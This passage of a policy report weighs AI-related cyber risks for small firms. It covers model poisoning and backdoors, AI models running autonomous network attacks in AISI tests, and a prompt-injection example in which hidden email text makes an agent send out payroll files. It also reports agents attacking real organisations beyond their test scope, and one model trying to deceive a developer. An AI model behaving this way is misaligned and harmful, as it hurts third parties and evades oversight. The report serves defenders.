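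Developers face a similar problem with the software packages they build on. In March 2025 a breach of GitHub Actions, a service that automates software builds, exposed secrets from more than 23,000 code repositories. In September a worm called Shai-Hulud spread by itself through more than 500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and stole developers' credentials. Neither attack targeted AI specifically, but a company like B builds its product from public packages and would be exposed in the same way. Extensions for AI agents also carry this risk, and a malicious one could use whatever access the agent has, such as access to C's mail and client files.

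Most evidence of tampered models comes from experiments. The lasting backdoors that NIST describes were in research models. The tampering with DeepSeek's R1 was real, but it reached deployers only through the developer. Every deployer that then used R1 received the altered behaviour.

The best-measured AI problem inside companies is unauthorised use by their own employees, which involves no attacker. Verizon reports that 45% of employees now regularly use AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reach AI services through accounts their employer doesn't control. In data from leak-detection software, unauthorised AI use has become the third most common careless act by insiders, and they upload source code more than any other kind of data. Companies that buy such software are probably larger than C, so employees at a small firm may be doing the same without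 the firm noticing.

### What attackers can reach in practice

An attack on machine learning that works in a laboratory may need access that real companies don't give. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the access assumed in research with the access given in practice. Its survey, run between April and July 2023, asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry about access to one project each. About a third (34%) worked for companies with fewer than 50 staff and 28% for companies with more than 1,000.

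The table shows how many respondents gave outsiders the access that each attack requires.

| Attack | What an outsider needs to do | Systems that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, to make a model less accurate | Reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor, to plant a hidden trigger | Reach the training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with full knowledge, to cause a wrong answer | Reach the model itself and submit inputs | 4.1% |
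| Evasion without full knowledge | Submit inputs only | 34.6% |
| Model stealing, to copy what a model does | Submit inputs and see the answers | 35.3% |
| Membership inference, to learn whether a record was in the training data | Submit inputs and see the answers | 37.3% |
| Property inference, to learn general facts about the training data | Read the weights | 4.8% |

These are the shares of systems that an outsider could try to attack, though some of them may resist the attack. About a quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access of any kind.

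Grosse and colleagues concluded that all six kinds of attack were possible in practice, but that researchers often overestimated what an attacker could do. Of 16 research papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker could change 10 to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents got that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. The attacks in most papers on model stealing needed between 100 and 100,000 queries. Respondents usually allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

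An attacker can sometimes get around limits on queries and on access to training data. A cap on queries per account does little against someone who opens thousands of accounts, as in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleged. While 72% of respondents kept their training data closed to outsiders, about half of that group took some of it from public sources. The malicious text reached DeepSeek's R1 through public sources.

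Nearly half of the respondents (48%) took a third party's model and trained it further, as Organisation B does, so they could inherit a flaw that somebody else had planted. Neither company size nor the respondent's knowledge of security had a statistically significant relationship with how much access outsiders had to the data, the model or its answers.

The study is least informative about firms like C. Grosse and colleagues wanted people who build or train models, so they excluded those who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. They also did not study prompt injection, and few companies in 2023 had agents that could open files and send mail. Anybody can email C's agent, and an attacker who can make it send files out doesn't need to see its answers. The respondents described their own systems, so they could have missed access they didn't know about.

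### When a small firm meets a strong attacker

The strongest reason to think that small firms may also face capable attackers is that some have access to larger firms' systems. Verizon found that 48% of all breaches involved a third party's services or software, a share that had risen by 60% in a year. This figure doesn't show how many of the third parties were small. But criminals used tokens from Salesloft, the company behind Drift and far smaller than Google, to get into a Google database that they might not have reached directly. In DSIT's survey, only 48% of large businesses reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, and smaller businesses were even less likely to.

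A supplier's connections change what an attacker can gain. If a gang could extort $40,000 from Organisation B alone, it would not spend $50,000 on the attack. But B also holds credentials that connect its program to 60 hospitals. If these let the gang extort an average of $20,000 from each hospital, the total would be

$40,000 + 60 × $20,000 = $1,240,000,

and the attack would be profitable even if only one attempt in ten succeeded. The figures are invented, but the reasoning explains why a gang might devote an OC3 operation to a company with two security engineers. B therefore can't infer the strength of its attackers from its own revenue.

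Valuable information can also attract spies to a small organisation that has no connection to a larger firm. In Verizon's data, espionage was a motive in 71% of breaches at utilities, 29% in agriculture and 19% in retail, but only 5% in professional services, which include accountancy, and 2% in healthcare. Verizon doesn't divide these figures by organisation size, but they suggest that a small engineering firm with plans of a power station has more reason to worry about spies than a large accountancy firm with ordinary clients.

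Criminals will also spend time on a victim when enough money is at stake. A travel company told DSIT's interviewers that it nearly lost half a million pounds to a telephone fraud after the attackers spent 12 months researching one person. That was a large business, but C moves money for 400 clients, so someone could steal more through it than its modest income suggests. A fraudster who could read its agent's mailbox would learn most of the background they needed in a few minutes.

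Strong attackers can also reach small firms without singling them out, through a flaw in widely used software. In December 2025, groups linked to China exploited a flaw in React Server Components, a popular tool for building web applications, to plant backdoors in cloud systems on a large scale. Once a group can exploit such a flaw, adding a small firm's server to its targets takes almost no extra work. A state intruder had also spent a long time inside the systems of F5, a maker of network equipment, and taken source code and details of flaws that F5 hadn't yet made public, so its customers didn't know to protect themselves against them.

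Installing updates quickly helps only after a fix exists. An analysis cited by Verizon found that attackers were using 29% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities before anyone had disclosed them. Once a fix is out, organisations take a median of 43 days to apply it fully, about three times the 14 days that Cyber Essentials allows for serious flaws. During that time, even criminals who could not have found the flaw themselves can use it.

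A state that gets into thousands of servers this way still has to choose which ones to spend time on. It would probably care more about B's connections to hospitals than C's tax returns, so a very capable attacker might break into C and do little harm. But C has no security staff to find the intruder, and if the intruder sells or abandons the access, the next person to use it may be a criminal who wants the tax returns.

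## How does AI assistance change what weak attackers can do?

A criminal who gets into a small firm's network still has to find the valuable files, reach them, and copy or lock them. That used to take skill that a weak attacker had to hire or do without. AI models can now do much of this work on small, poorly defended test networks, at a price a lone amateur could probably afford. They don't give the attacker an accomplice on the staff or physical access to the building, and researchers know much less about how they perform against a network that defenders are monitoring.

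### Cheap skill and RAND's grades

RAND's two lowest attacker grades each pair one person's skill with a budget, up to $1,000 for an OC1 amateur and $10,000 for an OC2 professional. This pairing holds only while skilled work keeps its usual price. If an expert charges $150 an hour, 20 hours of work costs $3,000, so an amateur with $1,000 can't do the work or pay an expert to do it. If a model does the same work for $100, the amateur can run something close to an OC2 operation on a tenth of the OC1 budget.

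It makes sense to grade such an operation by what it can do, since the defender has to stop the attack however much the attacker spent. But the operation doesn't fit neatly into OC2 either. An amateur with a good model may write better attack code than the professional RAND had in mind, yet have none of the professional's servers and accounts for launching attacks.

In 2024 RAND warned that its scores described what was feasible at the time, and that new ideas and infrastructure could make existing attacks more accessible. An organisation that chose its defences from those scores should check which attacks have since become feasible for less capable attackers.

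### A 32-step attack on a test network

The most useful measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. It built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. Each model tested starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

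In April 2026, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer version of the model. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight model Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with the best closed models, whose weights are private.

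| Model | Weights | Results published | Attempts completed | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Closed | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | July 2026 | None reported | 11 |
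| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best closed models | Closed | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise rates, so the difference between six and seven successes is not meaningful. The change from no completions to several within a few months is much harder to explain by chance. Mythos Preview also improved between versions released under the same name, so security teams take a risk when they rely on an old test of a model.

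AISI finds a similar trend on shorter tasks that test one skill at a time. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of the tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold a year. In November it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI can't yet tell whether progress has permanently sped up. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the newest models complete almost all of them.

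### What an attempt costs

An attempt on the 32-step network can use up to 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. All of these costs are well within an OC1 budget of $1,000.

However, none of these four models finished the network in AISI's published runs, and DeepSeek's very cheap model got less far than the others. AISI and CAISI don't give a price per attempt for the models that did finish. To see what a successful attack might cost, suppose a model with Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten costs $85 per attempt. An OC1 attacker could afford 11 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be

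1 - 0.9^11 ≈ 0.69,

or 69%. If the best closed models cost five times as much, $425, the same attacker could afford two attempts. At six successes in ten, the chance of at least one would be 84%. An OC2 attacker with $10,000 could pay for 23 such attempts, so the price of the model would hardly matter.

These sums are rough because, with only one completion in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. They also treat the attempts as independent, but on a real network the first few failures might set off an alarm, and the owner could then shut the attacker out. The comparison is still useful because even a large error in the price would leave the attempt cheaper than 20 hours of an expert's time.

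A rich attacker still has an advantage over a poor one who rents the same model, but each further percentage point of success costs more. In separate tests, AISI found that every doubling of the tokens used in an attempt added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds five points, the next five points take another 20 million tokens and the five after that take another 40 million.

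### How soon open-weight models catch up

AISI and CAISI tested the leading American models with the providers' safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. An ordinary customer gets a model that refuses some requests, and the provider can watch for misuse and close accounts. Criminals can try to get around these safeguards, but they may lose access to the model halfway through an attack.

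Nobody can take an open-weight model away from its user, who can remove its safeguards and run it on a private machine where no provider sees the requests. The safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro barely hindered AISI's tests, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks either.

AISI estimates that open-weight models match closed ones after a delay of four to seven months. On the shorter tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used only a few networks. Through most of 2025, AISI's internal tests had shown a delay of six to ten months.

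If the delay stayed the same, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. But AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made. The delay also differs between tasks. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network once, about three months after Mythos Preview first did, but it never achieved full control of the target on a separate set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

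Defenders can use the delay to find and fix flaws in their own systems with the closed models before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Organisation A, the invented frontier developer, can do a lot in four months, but Organisation C, the accountancy firm, may not hear about the problem until one of its technician's next few visits.

### What a model doesn't supply

The test gives the model access to the network from the start, so it skips the hardest part of many attacks. An attacker trying the same thing on Organisation C would first need a stolen password, a careless click or an unpatched machine. A model can write the fake email, but C's multi-factor login may still keep the attacker out.

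AISI's network also lacks people and software that look for intruders, and the test doesn't penalise the model for setting off alerts. The designers deliberately built a complete attack route through the network, which a real network might not have. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it has access, but can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

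Some attacks depend on resources that an AI model cannot supply. Of the 38 ways RAND lists for an attacker to get closer to model weights, 12 involve physical access or human intelligence, such as breaking into a building, bribing an engineer or placing a spy among the job applicants. A model could help to plan these attacks or write to the engineer, but a person still has to pay the bribe and take the risk. A model also cannot give an amateur the access that a state has built up over decades, or the legal power to intercept communications.

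This is somewhat reassuring for a company worried about OC4 attackers, but less so for one with careless staff, because the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even an OC1 attacker could exploit human mistakes.

### Attackers who have used AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic said the attackers got into a few of them. By its estimate, the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in to make a handful of decisions. The model's reports sometimes listed passwords that didn't work, so the attackers still had to check its results.

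This group was not weak, and it mostly relied on existing hacking tools. The case is evidence that AI saves labour, which lets the same number of people attack more victims. But the account comes from Anthropic itself, and outsiders can't easily check how much of the work the model did.

Less skilled criminals have also benefited. In August 2025, Anthropic described one person who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then demanded money not to publish it. Another user sold ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200, and seemed unable to write it without Claude's help.

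AI can help a weak attacker reach many victims. In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a small Russian-speaking group, or perhaps one person, had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon judged the attacker's skills to be limited. The attacker got in through management pages left open to the internet and weak passwords without a second factor, and usually moved on when a target had better defences. AI increased the number of victims, but the controls in Cyber Essentials or any similar baseline would have blocked these ways in.

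Later cases may be harder to stop with the same measures. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* mentions that Google disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed with AI. Installing updates promptly would not have stopped that exploit. One disrupted campaign doesn't establish that weak attackers can find such flaws routinely, but a small firm can no longer assume that only well-funded attackers have zero-days.

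### Attacks that nobody ordered

In the Anthropic and Amazon cases, people decided to attack, but several intrusions in 2026 happened because AI agents went beyond their assigned targets during tests of their hacking abilities.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to a later investigation by METR. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* had earlier reported that Hugging Face fended off the attack, with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

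AISI also had an incident between 25 and 28 July, when it ran 122 attempts with seven models on two simulated networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those attempts, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 even tried to deceive a real software developer. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the providers' filters. It saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. It worked with GitHub, the code-hosting service the agents had used, to remove what they had left behind.

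AISI has since studied this behaviour in full simulation, where no outsider can be harmed. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, again with the filters off.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because of its connection to their test, and the developer because of a piece of software. No human attacker picked either victim for money or secrets. A threat model that starts with a list of people who might want to harm the organisation would miss such attacks. So would one that assumes small organisations face only weak attackers, because a volunteer who maintains a popular software package could attract an agent as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

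These incidents are poor evidence of what criminals can do, since the developers and AISI gave the agents unusual freedom and a lot of computing power. They are more useful for deciding whom to protect. Even an organisation with nothing worth stealing should consider what an agent could do to it without being told to attack, if AI agents commonly use its service or software. The companies that run such tests can also reduce this danger by isolating the tests properly, which the victims can't do.

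### Does every organisation now face a stronger attacker?

In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also sees a potential shift in favour of attackers, according to Futurescot. On this view, even a twelve-person firm should no longer assume that its attackers will have only amateur skills, because AI can now give amateurs much of a professional's skill.

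AI assistance can make small organisations profitable to attack by reducing the cost of each attempt. Suppose a criminal could extort $20,000 from Organisation C and would succeed once in ten attempts, making each attempt worth $2,000 on average. If an attempt takes 20 hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, it costs $3,000 and the criminal leaves C alone. If a model can do the same work for $85, attacking C becomes profitable, even though nothing about C has changed. But if the criminal also has to spend $2,500 per attempt on buying access, negotiating and laundering the money, attacking C is unprofitable again. The danger to small firms therefore depends on how much of the total cost is for work that a model can do.

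Other officials expect more of the same kinds of attack. In its forecast to 2027, the NCSC thought it highly likely that AI would increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, without creating new kinds of attack. It also thought that only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations in the near term. The NCSC wrote this before any model had completed AISI's network, so the second judgement now looks less reliable than the first. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said in an interview for BCS's *Securing the age of AI* that AI lets attackers move "faster, not necessarily smarter".

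If that is right, the familiar measures should still work. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports that the British government recommends the same steps, including Cyber Essentials, against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, calls effective security controls the best defence as new flaws come to light. The Five Eyes agencies, in the text that the American NSA published, say that success will come from "getting the basics right".

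Defenders can use the same models as attackers. When AISI's engineers tested their own research platform, one model used under £150 of tokens to find a serious flaw that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens, but AISI also needed its most experienced engineers to separate the important reports from the noise. Defenders have to decide which suspected flaws are real and then repair them without breaking anything, while an attacker can try each one and ignore those that don't work.

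Organisation A has engineers who can do this, but Organisation C depends on its suppliers, so equally capable tools won't necessarily help the two sides equally. AISI's success on its own platform doesn't show that small firms are already getting the same benefit.

Breach rates could help to settle the disagreement. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 firms with basic measures suffer a breach each year, and 40 of every 1,000 without them do. If AI only doubles the number of ordinary attacks, the figures might rise to 20 and 80, and the basic measures would still prevent three-quarters of breaches. If AI lets weak attackers get past those measures, the figures might rise to 60 and 80. Both rates would rise in either case, so a rise in breaches alone wouldn't show which view is right.

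Insurers could make this comparison, since they ask customers about their security and see their claims. The firms would need to be similar in other ways, because a firm that buys good security may also have more to steal. Verizon's breach data and Chubb's claims figures both end in 2025, before Mythos Preview, so they can't yet show its effect. AISI plans simulated networks with active monitoring and response. If models finish those nearly as often as they finish The Last Ones, the argument that real defenders would stop them will be much weaker.

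AI might make attackers more dangerous by making them faster, even if it never invents a new kind of attack. If attackers with AI can exploit a serious flaw a day after the update appears, a firm could meet the 14-day deadline in Cyber Essentials and still be exposed for almost two weeks. Installing updates would still be the right defence, but the deadline would be too long.

For now, the known cases support keeping the basic measures, carrying them out faster, and assuming that an intruder who gets in will be competent. An amateur who once would have been lost after breaking into the first computer may now be able to use a model to work out where to look next. C should therefore worry more about which folders a single stolen login can open.

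Standards that describe attackers by their tools also need to be reinterpreted. Cyber Essentials and level one of Australia's Essential Eight are meant to counter widely available tools, which now include open-weight models that can attack a weakly defended network. Their descriptions therefore cover a more capable attacker than they did when they were written.

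## What can smaller organisations afford, and what should their suppliers do for them?

Organisation C, the invented accountancy firm, spends about $6,000 a year on security (£4,500 at $1.33 to the pound). That pays for updates, a few hours of a technician's time each month and perhaps a certificate. C could not make its mail-reading agent resist hidden instructions on any budget, because only the supplier can change the model. A fair division of work must therefore consider what each side can do as well as what it can afford.

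### Staff and money in small firms

Very few firms of C's size employ anyone to run their security. Levy says in *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line* that fewer than 35,000 of the world's roughly 359 million businesses, or about one in 10,000, have a chief information security officer. He gives no source for either figure, and he writes for Sophos, which sells security services to firms without such an officer.

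A survey by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found that 44% of micro firms (under ten staff) had an outside security provider in 2025, up from 39% a year earlier, and that 43% required a second proof of identity at login, up from 35%. But among firms with 10 to 49 staff, the share that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a business continuity plan covering cyber security fell from 53% to 44%. Only 21% of micro firms had a formal plan for responding to an incident, compared with 76% of large firms.

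Surveys contain more information about small firms' security measures than about their budgets. Executives interviewed for *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) said that security took 3% to 12% of their IT budgets. If C spent £30,000 a year on IT, the same range would give it £900 to £3,600 for security. That would buy two to eight days of a technician's time at £60 an hour, while the same percentage of a bank's IT budget can fund a whole department.

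Many small firms expect to spend more on security. In a vendor-commissioned survey of 2,210 businesses in eight markets, reported by SecurityBrief UK, 60% planned to increase their security budgets. But only 13% of micro firms and 21% of small ones called their approach to security proactive, compared with 48% of medium-sized firms.

### What certificates and AI security codes cost

The basic Cyber Essentials certificate is cheap. URM's *How much does it cost for a basic Level Cyber Essentials assessment?* lists fees of £320 for micro firms, £440 for small, £500 for medium and £600 for large. C would pay £440, about a tenth of its security budget. For the Plus version, Forensic Control (2026), a certification firm, charges £1,600 before tax for 10 to 49 users, which is more than a third of C's budget. C cannot afford ISO 27001, the best-known international standard for managing information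 security. ICAEW's *How do you become cyber certified* puts its cost at around £6,000 for micro businesses and up to about £30,000 for large organisations.

The fees don't cover the work of meeting the requirements. If C had to replace two old laptops for £1,200 and pay its technician for 20 extra hours, these would add £2,400 to the fee, which is more than five times the fee itself.

Price may not be the main obstacle, though. In DSIT's survey, 24% of businesses said they had controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas, but only 5% held the certificate (12% of small firms and 35% of large ones). Firms judged their own controls, so some of those reporting all five without the certificate would fail an assessment. But only 17% of businesses recognised the scheme when interviewers named it, so many firms that could pass have probably never considered applying.

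There is hardly any evidence of what it costs to follow AI security codes. Before finishing the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the voluntary British code on which ETSI built its standard, DSIT asked organisations whether the requirements would affect them financially or in other ways. According to the *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 62% of the 65 that answered said yes, but very few supplied figures. Some worried more about finding people with the right skills.

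The nearest official estimate is for general AI principles that existing regulators would apply. The UK government's *UK AI regulation impact assessment* puts their cost at £2.7 million for the transition and £23.7 million a year after that. These are national totals for a policy that isn't about security, so C can't use them to work out whether a security code would cost it £500 or £15,000.

DSIT defends its code on the grounds that good security costs less than a successful attack. This comparison leaves out how likely an attack is and how much the code would reduce that likelihood. If a code cost a firm £5,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a £50,000 attack from 5% to 3%, it would prevent only £1,000 in losses a year on average, even though the attack would cost ten times as much as the code.

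### The security poverty line

In 2011 Wendy Nather, then an analyst at 451 Research, coined the term "security poverty line" for the level below which an organisation can't protect itself effectively. She identified four things such an organisation may lack.

The most obvious constraint is money. TechSmart recounts Nather's example of a retailer with a small profit margin, which can't realistically spend as much on security as a larger organisation. The second constraint is expertise, because someone has to choose the tools, set them up and run them. The third is capability, by which Nather meant whether an organisation can apply a measure at all. For example, a firm can't secure a network it doesn't run. The last is influence, the power to make suppliers and partners change what they do.

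Size alone doesn't determine which organisations fall below the line. *Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) notes that some large organisations do, and cites a US Senate report that found severe underinvestment in security at eight federal agencies. Levy adds that some manufacturers with 200 people are above it.

Estimates of how many organisations are below it are rough. Herr and colleagues cite a British survey in which 36% of small and medium firms placed themselves below it in 2019. They also repeat a claim that 60% of small firms hit by a cyberattack go out of business within six months. That is hard to reconcile with DSIT's finding that the median cost of a firm's most disruptive attack was £0, unless the two figures rest on very different definitions of an attack.

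Nather's distinctions are more useful than these numbers because they show which kinds of help would work. A grant would let C buy better laptops, and a good technician would fill some of the gap in expertise. Neither would give C access to its AI agent's internals or make the supplier answer its calls. A customer that rents its AI can lack capability and influence even if it is fairly rich.

### How much should a firm spend?

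Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the best-known model for this question. A firm has some information to protect. Call v the chance that an attack on it would succeed with the firm's present defences, and L the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The firm's expected loss is then v × L. If it spends a further amount z, the chance of success falls to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

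(v − S(z, v)) × L − z.

The firm should keep spending until the last pound reduces its expected loss by exactly one pound. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra pound reduces the loss by less than the one before. For two broad families of the function S, they prove that the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

Assume that C has a 10% chance each year of losing £200,000. Its expected loss is

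0.10 × £200,000 = £20,000,

and the ceiling is £20,000 ÷ 2.718, or about £7,400.

The best amount to spend is often well below the ceiling. Suppose that spending z pounds would divide C's risk by 1 + z/2,000, so that £2,000 would halve it. This formula comes from one of Gordon and Loeb's two families.

| Extra spending per year | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
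|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 10% | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| £2,000 | 5% | £10,000 | £12,000 |
| £4,300 | 3.2% | £6,300 | £10,600 |
| £7,400 | 2.1% | £4,300 | £11,700 |

C does best at about £4,300. If it treated the ceiling as a target, it would be about £1,000 a year worse off.

The 37% figure follows from a short argument in which E is the expected loss before the extra spending, z is the best amount to spend in pounds, and x is the fraction of the loss that remains after spending it. The last of those pounds reduces the expected loss by one pound, which is a share 1/(xE) of the remaining loss. If every earlier pound removed at least as large a share, then z pounds must have cut the loss by a factor of at least e^(z/(xE)). The loss actually fell by a factor of 1/x, so z is at most E × x × ln(1/x). The expression x × ln(1/x) is never greater than 1/e, so z can't exceed E/e, or about 37% of E.

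The argument fails if later pounds remove a larger share of the risk than earlier ones. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that later work proved the 37% rule for every function relating spending to risk that lacks this feature. Such functions are called log-convex. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives an example of a function that breaks the rule, with the best spending reaching 50% of the loss.

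Small firms often face this kind of exception because they can't buy half a monitoring service. Suppose C's only option is a £12,000 service that cuts its risk from 10% to 2%. The service saves £16,000 a year, so it is worth buying even though it costs 60% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that the ceiling applies only if the firm already has some security in place and faces no new fixed costs. The £7,400 is therefore a limit on what C adds to its present £4,500.

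Certification schemes also come in steps. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) extends the model to a Japanese scheme that will rate companies from three to five stars. A company can declare three stars for itself but needs an outside certifier for four or five. If a customer demands four stars, a supplier that pays to get only halfway from three to four may be a little better protected but won't win the contract.

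The model also assumes that the firm cares only about its average loss and that no loss would be catastrophic. A £200,000 loss might close C, so its partners could reasonably pay more to avoid it than the model recommends, just as people buy fire insurance that costs more than their average loss from fires. Gordon and Loeb agree that a risk-averse firm should spend more.

C's largest difficulty will be estimating the 10% chance. Gordon and Loeb offer no simple way to find the probabilities, and the survey by Gordon and colleagues found that firms of all sizes had trouble estimating future losses. The ceiling falls to about £2,200 if the true chance is 3% and rises to about £14,700 if it is 20%. C should therefore use the model to check whether a quote is far out of proportion, not to set a budget to the nearest hundred pounds.

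### When others bear part of the harm

C's £200,000 includes only what C itself would lose. If criminals copied its files, clients might also face false tax claims, drained accounts and weeks of phone calls to their banks. Economists call such harm to others an externality.

Let the harm to clients be £300,000, none of which C pays. The total expected loss is now 10% of £500,000, or £50,000 a year. With the same assumption about how spending reduces risk, the best amount for everyone together is £8,000, because

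1 + 8,000/2,000 = 5 and 5² = 25 = £50,000 ÷ £2,000.

That £8,000 is nearly twice the £4,300 that suits C, and above C's own ceiling of £7,400. The increase would make C about £1,350 a year worse off, while its clients would gain about £3,500. A partner who turns down the extra spending may have correctly worked out what is best for the firm.

A breach at a small organisation can harm much larger ones. Herr and colleagues describe the attack on the American retailer Target, in which intruders broke into a small heating and air conditioning contractor and from there reached the payment card details of millions of customers. The contractor had no reason to budget for a loss on that scale.

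Gordon and colleagues found that the executives they interviewed gave little if any thought to externalities. They also argue that firms spend too little on security even to serve their own interests, since several companies sharply raised their security budgets only after a major breach. This is some evidence of underspending, but companies also learn about their risks from a breach, so higher spending afterwards doesn't prove that the earlier budget was unreasonable.

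The Mercatus Center (2012), a free-market research centre, replies that an externality doesn't necessarily mean the market has failed, because firms often end up bearing the cost themselves. This is a fair point about Organisation B, which sells discharge letter software to 60 hospitals, because the hospitals can write security requirements into the contract, demand compensation for a breach, and leave. But C's 400 clients are mostly families and shops that can't judge its security, and most wouldn't know whose breach had exposed their bank details.

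A government rule that made C spend more could backfire. Gordon and colleagues show that if a firm has a fixed budget and already spends it well, a rule that redirects the money will lower its security. If C had to spend £2,000 of its £4,500 on policies and formal reviews, its technician would have less time to install updates. The executives they surveyed thought cost sharing, grants and tax relief would do most to increase their spending. These would help C too, but C still couldn't fix the agent's weaknesses itself.

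### Dividing the work for C's agent

The table divides up the work of protecting C's agent, which sends some replies without a human check.

| Task | Who can do it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Model robustness | Platform | Train and test the model so that fewer hidden instructions work |
| Safe defaults | Platform | Deliver the agent with risky actions, such as sending files to new addresses, switched off |
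| Isolation | Platform | Keep C's files apart from other customers' files, and limit what a hijacked agent can reach |
| Logging | Platform | Record what the agent read, opened and sent, in a form that C's technician can search |
| Permissions | C | Decide which folders and mailboxes the agent may open |
| Accounts | C | Require a second proof of identity and close the logins of people who leave |
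| Approval of payments | C | Have a person check new bank details by phoning the client |
| Noticing misuse | Both | The platform spots patterns across customers; C knows which requests make sense |
| Responding to an incident | Both | The platform suspends the agent and supplies the records; C warns clients and banks |
| New features | Both | The platform explains what a feature can reach; C decides whether to allow it |

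An email might look like a question about a tax return but contain hidden text telling the agent to send the payroll folder to an outside address. A robust model may ignore the text. If it doesn't, a default that blocks attachments to unknown addresses can stop the message. If C has switched that default off because it was annoying, the attack can still fail if the agent has no access to payroll. If the folder does go out, C can use the log to work out whose records it contained and warn 30 clients instead of all 400.

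The supplier's measures and the organisation's multiply each other's effect. If C receives 100 such emails a year and the model resists 98 of them, two get past it. If C's staff have to approve anything the agent sends to a new address and they catch nine bad messages in ten, an average of 0.2 attacks succeed each year, or one every five years. If they approve everything without looking, two succeed each year. Two also succeed if the staff are careful but the supplier releases a worse model that resists only 80. These figures assume that staff are as likely to catch the attacks that fool the model as any others, which is optimistic because a convincing message may deceive both.

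Some of C's tasks also depend on the platform providing the necessary controls. For example, C can't restrict the agent to three folders if the product only allows access to all files or none.

### What the platforms' terms say

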